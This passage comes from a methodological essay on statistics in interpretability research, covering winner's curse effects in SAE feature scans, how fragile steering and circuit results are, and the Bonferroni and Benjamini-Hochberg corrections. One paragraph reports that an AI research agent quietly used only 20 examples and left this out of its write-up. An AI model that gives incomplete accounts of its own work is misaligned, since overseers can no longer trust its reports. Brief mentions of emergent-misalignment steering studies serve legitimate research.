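standard deviations above that value. This is 2.1 for ten scores, 3.7 for 1,000, 4.4 for 16,384 and 5.4 for 2.56 million. A rate measured on 20 prompts has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points when the true rate is 10%, so the approximation puts the best of 16,384 inert features at about 40%. The exact calculation gives a somewhat higher figure because, with a low base rate and few prompts, the distribution of counts has a longer tail on the right than a bell curve does.

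Because the square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, running 156 times as many tests only raises the typical best score from nine to 11. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so quadrupling the prompts halves the overshoot. Halving it by searching less would mean testing about 11 features instead of 16,384. With 200 prompts per feature, the best inert feature in the smaller scan would appear to have a success rate of about 19%.

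Selection exaggerates the scores of real features too. Suppose a real feature raises the rate of doubt to 30%. If the researcher keeps only features that score at least six out of 20, this one passes 58% of the time, with an average score of 37% when it passes. If the threshold is nine, it passes only 11% of the time, and its average score when it passes is 48%. A higher threshold therefore removes more inert features but further exaggerates the effects of the real ones that pass.

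Asiaee (2026) warns in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the same effect applies to measures of uncertainty. If a researcher scans many components or circuits and selects the one with the best score, an ordinary confidence interval around that score is too optimistic, because the interval is valid only for a component or circuit chosen in advance.

### A search inside a single test

A researcher who steers with only one feature can still search through different ways to analyze the results. The full results of the simulation by Simmons and colleagues show how quickly the false positive rate rises when such choices are combined. Each group started with 20 observations, and an experiment counted as a false positive if any permitted analysis was significant.

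| Flexible choice | False positives at *p* < 0.05 | False positives at *p* < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Controlling for gender, or testing its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Dropping, or not dropping, one of three conditions | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| The first two together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
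| The first three together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

If the four choices acted independently, the false-positive rates in the first four rows would combine to about 36%. The simulated rate is much higher because every combination of options is another possible test. Three outcome measures, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four ways of handling the conditions make 72 tests. The familywise formula would give 98% for 72 independent tests, but these overlap heavily, so the simulated rate matches that of about 18 independent tests.

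Tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the actual error rate by less than a factor of five, because all four choices together multiply the nominal rate by 12 at the 0.05 level and by more than 21 at the 0.01 level.

Simmons and colleagues also simulated a researcher who starts with ten observations per group, tests after every further observation in each group, and stops when the result is significant or each group reaches 50. This stopping rule alone produces false positives 22% of the time. They cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results. Doing this is at least as easy in a steering experiment, where running another batch of prompts takes a few minutes of computing.

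Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) says that many later articles cited the simulation behind the 60.7% figure to suggest that a large share of psychology's published findings are false. But Simmons and colleagues simulated only experiments with no real effect, so 60.7% is the chance of a positive result when the null hypothesis is true. To judge a positive result, readers need the chance that the null hypothesis is true given that result, which also depends on how often researchers test effects that are real.

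### What share of the positive results is true?

Let *R* be the prior odds, meaning the number of candidates that really work divided by the number that don't. Power is the probability that a candidate that works passes the test, and *α* is the probability that an inert one does. For every inert candidate, a search produces on average *α* false positives and power × *R* true ones, so

share of positive results that are true = (power × *R*) / (power × *R* + *α*)

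The false discovery rate is approximately one minus this share. The running example provides *α* and the power to detect features that raise the rate of doubt from 10% to 30%. The prior odds are harder to estimate, but a few experiments indicate their rough size.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on narrowly harmful data makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They ranked features by how much this training had changed their activity, read the labels of the top 200, and chose about 30 candidates per model with labels related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or similar themes. When they steered well-behaved models with these candidates, 20% of the candidates induced harmful answers. That rate may be a little high, because they tried extra steering strengths on promising features.

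They also drew 50 features per model at random from the same top-200 pools. In the three models for which they give averages, the best rate of coherent harmful answers averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. Choosing features by their labels clearly improved the odds of finding ones that steered well, but a feature's rank by change in activity did not predict how well it steered.

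In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had earlier run a larger search in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They started from 2.1 million features, shortlisted the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered with each of them, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. More than ten may have worked, but the result suggests prior odds of around one in a hundred for that kind of shortlist.

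The scenarios below borrow these proportions. The blind scan assumes that ten of the 16,384 features really work, which is a guess.

| Scenario | Prior odds | True share with a bar of 6 in 20 | True share with a bar of 9 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature picked from its label before any steering test; 20% of such features work | 1 to 4 | 93% | 99.8% |
| A shortlist of 1,000 features; 10 work | 1 to 99 | 34% | 95% |
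| A blind scan of 16,384 features; 10 work | 1 to about 1,640 | 3% | 54% |

Six doubtful answers out of 20 are good evidence that a feature works in the first scenario but nearly worthless in the last, where about six real features pass along with 184 inert ones. Requiring nine doubtful answers considerably increases the share of passing features that are real, but the researcher then misses 89% of the features that work. In the blind scan, she would expect one real feature and one inert one to pass, and she couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

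A researcher who starts with a good prior can still get mostly false positive results if she allows herself too many choices afterwards. If she picks her feature from its label but her later choices raise *α* to 60.7%, as in the simulation, at most 29% of her positive results are true, even with perfect power.

The 20% may also be too high for many label-based choices, because labels are based on what activates a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that knowing when features are active is not, in general, enough to determine what intervening on them will do. Ordinary text moves the activations in only some directions, so we can't learn from it how the model responds to a push in another direction.

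They illustrate this with Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical search ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They say they chose this example after the main analysis.

The wider results in the same paper don't depend on that example. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for the model's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in the activations). The probe reads only the last token and predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, which probably explains why it does worse than chance.

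In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents as interpretability researchers, several agents found features that almost perfectly separated texts with a concept from texts without it, but very few of these features became reliable steering directions. Feature labels can also be poor. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, only 288 of the dictionary's 16,384 features scored above 0.75 on a measure of interpretability, and 7,500 scored below the level expected by chance.

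Some studies report more encouraging proportions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that typically 10% to 15% of features are steerable in the deeper layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Arad and colleagues amplified randomly sampled features on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured whether the words most closely associated with each feature became more likely. About 40% of the features passed a low threshold on this measure.

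Both figures, however, count features that steer towards any concept. Few features steer towards the particular behaviour a researcher wants to control, so her odds of finding one in a blind scan are far worse. Arad and colleagues also found that the features with the strongest effect on the output were rarely the ones that best matched their input, which is further evidence against choosing features by label.

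### Why nobody knows the real rate

Applying the formula to published work requires the number of candidates, the share that really work, and the power of each test. Wang and colleagues report every step of their search, from 2.1 million features to ten, but many papers report only how many features remained at the end.

The best data on this come from a neighbouring field. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods to genomics, and checked 100 of them by hand. Most papers reported only one to three cases in which an explanation agreed with known biology, and they typically did not disclose whether the researchers had examined other cases or whether any had failed. Few of these papers are likely to involve steering or ablation, so the figures don't apply directly to intervention experiments,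 but reporting a few good examples is a familiar habit there too.

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much such examples prove by applying five interpretability methods to models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. For two of the five proteins, the methods almost never pointed to the true binding site, but it was easy to find individual sequences where an explanation looked right.

If a paper doesn't report how many features were tested, reading it more closely won't recover the number. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which includes an audit of five published papers, states that a methods section can establish only what a paper says, not what its authors did. A researcher may have run a control and left it out, just as she may have left out 30 failed features.

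Rerunning the code helps only if the rerun covers everything the original researcher tried. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations of the form "the decision would have changed if this input had been different". It concludes that cherry-picking can look exactly like ordinary variation, even to an outsider with generous access. Reproducing a stated procedure doesn't prove that the researcher tried no others.

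Automated research leaves better logs, at least in principle. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that reran interpretability studies done by other AI agents. One agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, and the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. This choice made the result look worse, so it was hardly an attempt to get a favorable one, but nobody could have discovered it from the write-up. The most common inconsistency in these studies was a missing test of statistical significance.

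The 3% and 93% in the table each depend on the scenario assumed, and nobody can yet say which scenario best describes the published literature. The false discovery rate would be low if most researchers picked a few features by label and tested them once, but it could be very high if they tried hundreds without reporting it, and the published papers might look much the same in either case.

### Results that survive any plausible search

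No realistic number of undisclosed attempts would explain a strong enough effect. Suppose a feature raises the rate of doubt from 10% to 90%. It will produce doubt in at least 15 of 20 trials about 99% of the time. An inert feature has about a one in 100 billion chance of doing so, so the search of 2.56 million tests should produce about 0.00002 such results by chance.

More prompts also help distinguish a modest effect from chance. A 30% success rate on 20 prompts means six doubtful answers, which 184 inert features in the smaller scan would match. The same rate on 200 independent prompts means 60 doubtful answers, and an inert feature has less than a one in ten trillion chance of reaching that. False discoveries are most likely when a modest effect is measured on few prompts, especially if the behaviour is fairly common without steering.

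The circuits that Asiaee evaluated are far outside that region. They perform the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, and patching their activations into a corrupted run restored between 96% and 97% of the original behaviour on average, over 2,000 samples. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)) of the measured average with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With *n* = 2,000 and *δ* = 0.05, this margin is 0.030. If someone had picked the circuit as the best of 2.56 million candidates on those same samples, correcting for that selection by dividing *δ* by 2.56 million would widen the margin only to 0.068. For the largest circuit, which scored 0.972, the bound would still put the true average above 0.90.

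The strongest feature Vetter and colleagues found is similarly hard to attribute to luck. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a feature labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" made 62% of its answers harmful but coherent, while the unsteered versions gave at most one such answer in 240. Chance in sampling the answers can't explain that gap, but the 240 answers came from only eight questions, so the rate on other questions could be quite different.

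Some large effects have already held up on new cases. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports steering experiments on sign errors in mathematics, using five models and two tasks. The researchers set numerical pass marks before any held-out data existed. Steering flipped 93% of the held-out cases in the best of the ten model-task combinations and 4% in the worst, which involved a model where the errors had seemed easiest to locate.

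## How much do results change with the layer, coefficient, prompts and metric?

A steering effect can be far too large to be due to chance and still depend heavily on the experimental settings. Several teams have varied one kind of choice at a time and measured how much the result changed.

### Features, labels and layers

Arad and colleagues measured how much a better choice of feature improves steering. They gave a feature a high "output score" if amplifying it on a neutral prompt made one of its 20 associated tokens likely. These are the tokens that the feature's direction most strongly promotes. They found them by multiplying the direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores (the logit lens).

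One study sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, steered with each feature on 50 sentence openings, and counted how often each feature's 20 tokens appeared in the continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Part of the gain comes from the layer, since output scores are near zero in the first half of the network and rise in the last third. Restricting the sample to later layers raised the average to about 0.8 without filtering by output score.

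This comparison is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and the measure of success. A second test avoids this by using the concepts from *AxBench* and its grades, which an LLM assigns on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Mean steering score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published *AxBench* result for SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
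| Same rerun, output score of 0.1 or more | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the last row with the first. Compared with their unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31, where three quarters of the total increase came before any filtering. They suggest that the rerun may differ from the original benchmark because they sampled different instructions or because the LLM judge is unstable. Filtering also drops every concept whose feature fails the test, so the last row probably covers an easier set of concepts than the others.

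Ronge and colleagues show that a feature's label helps little with this choice. They found more than 150 features in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels mention coffee. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the label "references to coffee" but respond to different words and change the output in different ways. Layer 18 alone has five coffee features. For each of these, the researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit its label, such as "Cold brew" for the one about drinks. The matching feature was the most active of the five on only two lists.

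They also found that steering worked best in the middle layers, while steering early layers produced chaotic text and steering late layers had little effect. That conflicts with the results from Gemma, where late layers did best. The studies used different models, but they also measured success differently. A late-layer feature that directly promotes the token "hair" scores well when researchers count that token, even if the text isn't really about hair.

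### Coefficients

The Eiffel Tower experiment examined a single feature in detail. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical length of the activation vector grows roughly in line with the layer number, so it is about 15 in layer 15. Steering did almost nothing until the added vector was about half that long. In a narrow range just above this threshold, the model mentioned the tower in readable sentences, but with longer vectors it wrote "E E E E". Coefficients also do not transfer well between models. Anthropic had reported using five to ten times a feature's highest observed activity, or about 25 to 50 for this feature, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

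Even the best coefficient failed on most prompts. An answer with no zero among its three grades has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so the average of 0.44 means at least 56% of answers had a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency.

The disagreement with *AxBench* over whether clamping works better than adding is harder to interpret. The two experiments used different models, SAEs, concepts and judges. The Eiffel Tower test also clamped the feature at the coefficient that had worked best for adding. Any of these factors could explain the disagreement, so neither result supports a general rule.

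Ronge and colleagues give examples of sharper changes. They steered with a feature about coffee and health on the prompt "My favorite drink is". At a coefficient of 5, the model named coffee. At 6 it first named hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. With a tennis feature, a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and a coefficient of 2 changed it to tennis. Each output was sampled once, with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0.5. Another seed might have given soccer without any steering, so the change to soccer could be due to sampling. The examples show that one output per coefficient is not enough to find the useful range.

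### Prompts

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024), one of the first systematic studies of this question, found that the success of steering depends mainly on the target behaviour. Steering failed for some behaviours, and on many individual prompts it shifted the model's output in the opposite direction from the one intended.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) followed this up with the same 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. They built a steering vector for each behaviour by averaging the difference between the model's activations with and without the behaviour over 250 questions. They added the vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured the change in the gap between the logits (raw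 token scores) of the two answers.

They repeated this with seven ways of writing the prompts that produce the vector. These differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, began with an instruction, and included five worked examples. The test prompts stayed the same. All seven had a positive average effect, from 0.58 to 1.30, and none was clearly the best. But each moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

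Steering made the desired answer less likely on those questions, and sampling noise can't explain these reversals because logits involve no random choice of tokens. Reversing a small vector roughly reverses its effect, so random vectors would on average push about half of all questions the wrong way. For the behaviour with the most reversals, the steering vector was no more consistent than a random one.

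Vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. With 5 to 30 training examples, vectors of the same type varied so much between random draws of examples that the variation hid any difference between types. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated draws had a cosine similarity above 0.99. At that sample size, the differences between prompt types are real, but they have little effect on average performance.

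Braun and colleagues also found a way to predict which behaviours are hard to steer. The steering vector is an average of the differences between activations with and without the behaviour, one for each training question. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions, so that their average represented them well. The mean cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector was 0.48 in the six most steerable sets of questions and 0.19 in the six least steerable. Steering also worked better when the two kinds of activations formed clearly separate groups along the steering direction.

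In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted in February 2026, Braun (2025) proposes these measurements as a practical diagnostic. Researchers can compute them from the training examples before seeing any steered output, so using them to choose a behaviour does not add selection on the results. Braun ranks behaviours by how steeply the average effect rises across seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope depends on all seven, so one lucky coefficient cannot raise it much. The evidence comes from one model and one family of multiple-choice questions.

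### Models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original papers had each used only a handful of models.

Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. If a model sees five countries with their capitals, it will usually give the capital of a sixth. To make a "function vector", a researcher averages the output of selected attention heads (components that move information between token positions) over many such prompts, then adds the average to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. To use a "task vector", the researcher copies a residual stream vector from a prompt with examples and overwrites the vector at the same layer in a prompt without them. Da Silva and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with the same model's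 accuracy when it sees five examples, on 11 tasks including antonyms, past tenses and translation.

| Share of model-task pairs that reach | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each model and task. The full search also covers eight choices for the number of attention heads and eight for the strength, which makes 64 settings per layer instead of two, or 2,048 instead of 64 in a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues scored each function vector setting on 50 word pairs and kept the highest score, so the winner's curse inflates the figures. This makes the failures more convincing, because nearly half of the model-task pairs missed the 90% mark even with inflated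 scores.

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers. Results also depended on the number of heads. On countries and capitals, the function vector for one Mistral model needed 128 heads to have any effect and kept improving up to 512, half of the total, even though function vectors are supposed to work because a few heads carry the task.

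The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favoring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It raised the accuracy of Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family used in the original paper, from 26% to 32% on a test of truthfulness. Of nine other models, one improved by three percentage points, five stayed the same, and three got worse. Da Silva and colleagues found no convincing explanation in the models' architecture or training.

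### Metrics

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the intervention does. The Eiffel Tower model's average grades on 400 prompts were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages is 1.00. The reported score of 0.44 is instead the average of the harmonic means for each answer. If two papers use "harmonic mean" for these different calculations, a reader could easily compare their scores as if they were the same measure.

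Da Silva and colleagues found a larger problem in the published results for DoLa. The original calculation treated the method's raw scores as log-probabilities without normalising them, which can unfairly reward or penalise longer answers. DoLa had appeared to raise Llama 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.64 on a measure of how much probability the model gives to correct answers. With proper normalisation the score reached only 0.52, so just over half of the gain disappeared. This was an error rather than a defensible choice, but a reader can't tell the difference from the final score alone.

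### Circuits

Circuit discovery has more steps than steering, and each step can amplify small differences. A typical method scores every connection in the network by patching activations, averages the scores over a set of prompts, and keeps the connections above a threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examined these steps in three small models. Méloux also led the work on dead salmon and random networks.

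They first computed exact patching scores in GPT-2 small, where a connection's score typically varied between prompts by about half of its mean. Scores from the fast approximations that most researchers use on larger models varied more, often by more than their mean. They then measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

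Méloux and colleagues resampled the original set of prompts 100 times with replacement to imitate drawing a new sample. Circuits from these resampled sets had an average overlap of 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.80, and generating new sets of the same kind gave 0.79. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

Their most striking figure comes from changing the analysis settings for an instruction-tuned Llama model on the task of completing a span of years with a later year. One setting produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086. The median circuit had 28 connections and the other had ten, and they shared three. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, since even if all ten connections had been among the 28, the overlap would have been only 0.36.

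The circuits' agreement with the full model varied much less than their structure. Six of the seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, although their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. On the "Mary and John" task, by contrast, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so it is not surprising that they had little in common.

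Different circuits can therefore do the same job about equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in structure correspond to differences in computation. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a meaningless sequence. The researchers drew tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common words, and added a control set that mixed all four. They drew each of these five sets three times independently and extracted one circuit per draw in each of five models, for a total of 75.

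Two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.39 to 0.79 on average, depending on the model. Circuits from different bands overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 less, but the difference was statistically reliable in every model. A researcher could have concluded from this difference that the models handle rare and common words with different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues then added the connections found in only one band to the core that all bands shared. These connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas connections that did something special for rare words should have helped mostly with rare words. In the four larger models, connections shared by most of the bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific connections appeared in all three draws.

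Each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing any one of them left the model with an accuracy below 1%, so they are not chance findings. But the results don't support the claim that a particular list of connections is *the* mechanism. Makou and colleagues also trained small networks that did use separate components for two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. They did not look for specialisation within single components, and their tests could miss very small effects.

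The choice of metric affects whether differences between circuits are visible. A common way to test a circuit keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. A stricter test keeps only the connections selected for the circuit. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, enough to hide almost any difference between circuits.

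### Running every defensible choice

Most of these studies vary one or two choices at a time. Steegen and colleagues proposed a more complete approach in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). A multiverse analysis has five steps:

1. State the claim and the quantity it is about.
2. List the choices that could affect the result, with the defensible options for each.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense together.
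4. Run all the remaining combinations.
5. Report the whole distribution of results, and which choices move it most.

Suppose a researcher claims that steering with a "doubt" feature makes a model express more doubt when people ask it for advice. She chooses four coefficients, two rules for which tokens to steer, and two ways of scoring the answers, for 16 combinations. She runs each on the same 200 prompts and subtracts the rate of doubtful answers without steering, about 10%, from the rate with steering. The invented results below are in percentage points.

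| Coefficient | Every token, LLM judge | Every token, word list | Generated tokens, LLM judge | Generated tokens, word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 6 | +14 | +9 | +10 | +7 |
| 8 | +21 | +15 | +18 | +11 |
| 10 | +3 | +12 | +9 | +14 |

A paper that reported only one result would probably give +21. The grid shows that the effect at a coefficient of 8 ranges from 11 to 21 points, depending on the scoring and the token positions. At a coefficient of 10, the word-list score still indicates plenty of doubt but the judge finds much less, probably because the model has started to repeat "perhaps" in broken sentences.

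Julia Rohrer and colleagues object to summarising a multiverse by its median unless all the results estimate the same quantity, because otherwise they aren't comparable. The table's four rows estimate different quantities, so their median of 9.5 points is a poor summary. The effect of a small push is a different quantity from the effect of a large one, and the researcher isn't uncertain about which is correct. She should plot the effect against the coefficient and keep the grid for choices that are alternative ways to estimate the same quantity. The two scoring methods qualify only if both are meant to measure expressed doubt. If the word list measures the use of hedging words instead, its results are evidence about a different claim.

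The same objection applies to some of the work on circuits. Méloux and colleagues varied the amount of noise used to corrupt the input and found that the circuits changed, most erratically at a moderate noise level. They acknowledge that changing the noise also changes the question, from which components matter under a small disturbance to which matter under a large one. Some of the variation they report therefore comes from asking different questions and isn't evidence that the results are unstable.

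The proportion of positive results in a multiverse also depends on which combinations the researcher includes, so 12 positive results out of 16 do not mean the claim has a 75% chance of being true. The researcher could add three more word lists and change the proportion without learning anything about the claim.

### When many teams choose

Researchers who build a grid choose what goes into it. One way around this is to give many teams the same data and question and let each decide how to analyse the data.

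In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had 70 teams test the same nine hypotheses on fMRI scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. No two teams used the same sequence of analysis steps. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others almost none did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended on which team wrote the paper.

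The teams' brain maps were often much more alike than their conclusions. Many disagreements appeared only when the teams applied thresholds and decided whether a region counted as active. Circuit discovery has the same weakness, because a small difference in a connection's score can determine whether it is kept or dropped, which changes the resulting circuit.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026) extended the approach to 100 published studies, with at least five independent analysts for each. Only 34% of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

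These analysts had to use data that someone else had collected. Steering researchers can usually rerun the whole experiment, which gives them more choices to vary but also makes a multiverse analysis much easier. Testing another coefficient takes some computing time, whereas adding a condition to an fMRI study means scanning more people.

### Narrow effects and lucky ones

A result that appears at only one setting might be a real effect with a narrow range, or the luckiest of many tries. The first results to check are those at neighbouring settings. In the invented grid, the effect rises from 4 to 8 under all four combinations of scoring and token positions. With 200 prompts in each condition and a base rate near 10%, chance typically moves each difference by about 3 points, so it would be unlikely to produce that pattern. If the grid had one +8 among values between −4 and +4, luck would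 be a good explanation.

A real effect can appear at only one tested coefficient when its useful range is narrower than the gaps between the coefficients. For example, a grid with only 4, 8 and 12 might show a high result only at 8. The researcher then needs a finer sweep around 8, where a real effect should weaken gradually on both sides.

Repeating the experiment with new prompts at the same setting is more decisive, because a real but narrow effect will recur at the same coefficient, while a chance result will usually disappear or appear at a different one. Suppose a feature produced doubt in nine of 20 answers at one coefficient and nowhere else. If its true rate there is 30%, the chance that at least 20 of 100 new answers will express doubt is about 99%. For an inert feature, the chance is about 0.2%.

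A multiverse analysis can't replace this repetition if it uses the prompts on which the researcher found the feature. An LLM judge and a word list will tend to agree when they score the same lucky answers, and neighbouring coefficients are tested on the same lucky prompts. If she picked the feature as the best of 16,384 on those prompts, selection alone could make the whole grid look consistently good.

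## Can corrections for multiple testing handle a scan of features?

A correction for multiple testing makes each test harder to pass as the number of tests grows. The two best-known corrections need only a list of p-values, so a researcher can apply them to a scan she has already run. In the running example, she steers the model with each of 16,384 features on 20 prompts. Without steering, the model expresses doubt in 10% of its answers.

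### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction keeps the familywise error rate at or below *α* across *m* tests by accepting a result only if its p-value is at most *α*/*m*. Each inert feature then passes with probability at most *α*/*m*. The probability that at least one passes is no greater than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most *α* because there are at most *m* inert features. This bound holds however the tests depend on one another.

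With *α* = 0.05 and 16,384 tests, the p-value must be at most 0.0000031. An inert feature produces 10 or more doubtful answers out of 20 with probability 0.0000072, and 11 or more with probability 0.0000007, so a feature needs at least 11 to pass. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual familywise error rate is only about 1.2%.

The correction severely reduces statistical power. A feature that raises the rate of doubt to 30% reaches 11 out of 20 only 1.7% of the time. If the dictionary contains ten such features, the scan misses all of them in 84% of attempts. The few that pass score 57% on average, nearly double their true rate, so the correction also makes the winner's curse worse.

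Testing fewer features lowers the significance threshold, but slowly. The threshold is ten out of 20 for 1,000 features, eight for 30, and five for a single feature. The researcher can use a lower threshold only if she chose her shortlist without looking at steering results on these prompts.

### Benjamini-Hochberg

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a researcher who only wants a list of leads, because it controls the false discovery rate instead of the familywise error rate:

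1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the target FDR.
3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is at or below that limit.
4. Accept the first *k* results.

If the researcher accepts every feature with a p-value up to *t*, they will accept at most about *mt* inert features on average. Dividing *mt` by the number of accepted features estimates the share of them that are inert, and the procedure picks the largest *t* that keeps this estimate at or below *q*.

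With *q* = 10%, the limit rises by 0.0000061 with each rank. A score therefore passes only if enough features reach it:

| Doubtful answers out of 20 | p-value | Features that must score at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0000007 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0000072 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.00006 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.00042 | 69 |
| 7 | 0.0024 | 391 |

Suppose the five best features score 12, 10, 10, 9 and 9. Only the first is significant after a Bonferroni correction, and the first three are significant after Benjamini-Hochberg. But if the dictionary contains ten features that raise the rate to 30%, about four scans out of five yield no significant features under Benjamini-Hochberg.

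The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version that holds under any dependence divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 10.3 here. Under this stricter version, a single feature with 11 out of 20 no longer passes. The FDR is also an average over many scans, so the share of false discoveries in any one scan can be much higher than 10%.

Steering each feature at several coefficients can push the share of false features well above the target, even when the share of false positives among tests stays close to it. With eight coefficients per feature there are 131,072 tests, and a score of ten out of 20 passes if at least ten tests reach it. Two strong features that each reach it at five coefficients supply those ten tests. Typically, about one test of an inert feature will also pass. One of the 11 passing tests is then a false positive, which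 is close to the 10% target, but one of the three passing features is false. A researcher who wants to control the share of false features should first reduce each feature to a single p-value, corrected for the number of coefficients, and then apply the procedure.

### Buying back the power

Testing each feature on more prompts restores the power lost to the correction. The table again assumes ten features with a true rate of 30%. Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds depend on how many features score well, so the table uses the typical values for such a scan.

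| Prompts per feature | Bonferroni bar | Chance that a real feature passes | Usual Benjamini-Hochberg bar | Chance that a real feature passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 1.7% | 11, or 10 if two reach it | 3% |
| 50 | 18 | 22% | 16 | 43% |
| 100 | 27 | 78% | 24 | 92% |
| 200 | 42 | over 99% | 39 | over 99% |

At 100 prompts, the researcher has to generate about 1.6 million answers instead of 330,000, but either correction then finds most of the real features.

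More prompts also make unimportant effects easier to detect. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, prove a version of this for randomised trials in which researchers look for a treatment's effects among SAE features. As the trial grows, every feature even slightly entangled with the true effect becomes significant, with or without a Bonferroni correction. They suggest accepting the strongest feature, adjusting the others for it, and testing again.

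The same thing can happen in a steering scan. If steering in any direction raised the rate of doubt from 10% to 11%, about half of all 16,384 features would pass a Bonferroni-corrected test at 18,000 prompts each. Comparing them with matched random controls can exclude them.

### The permutation test on the maximum

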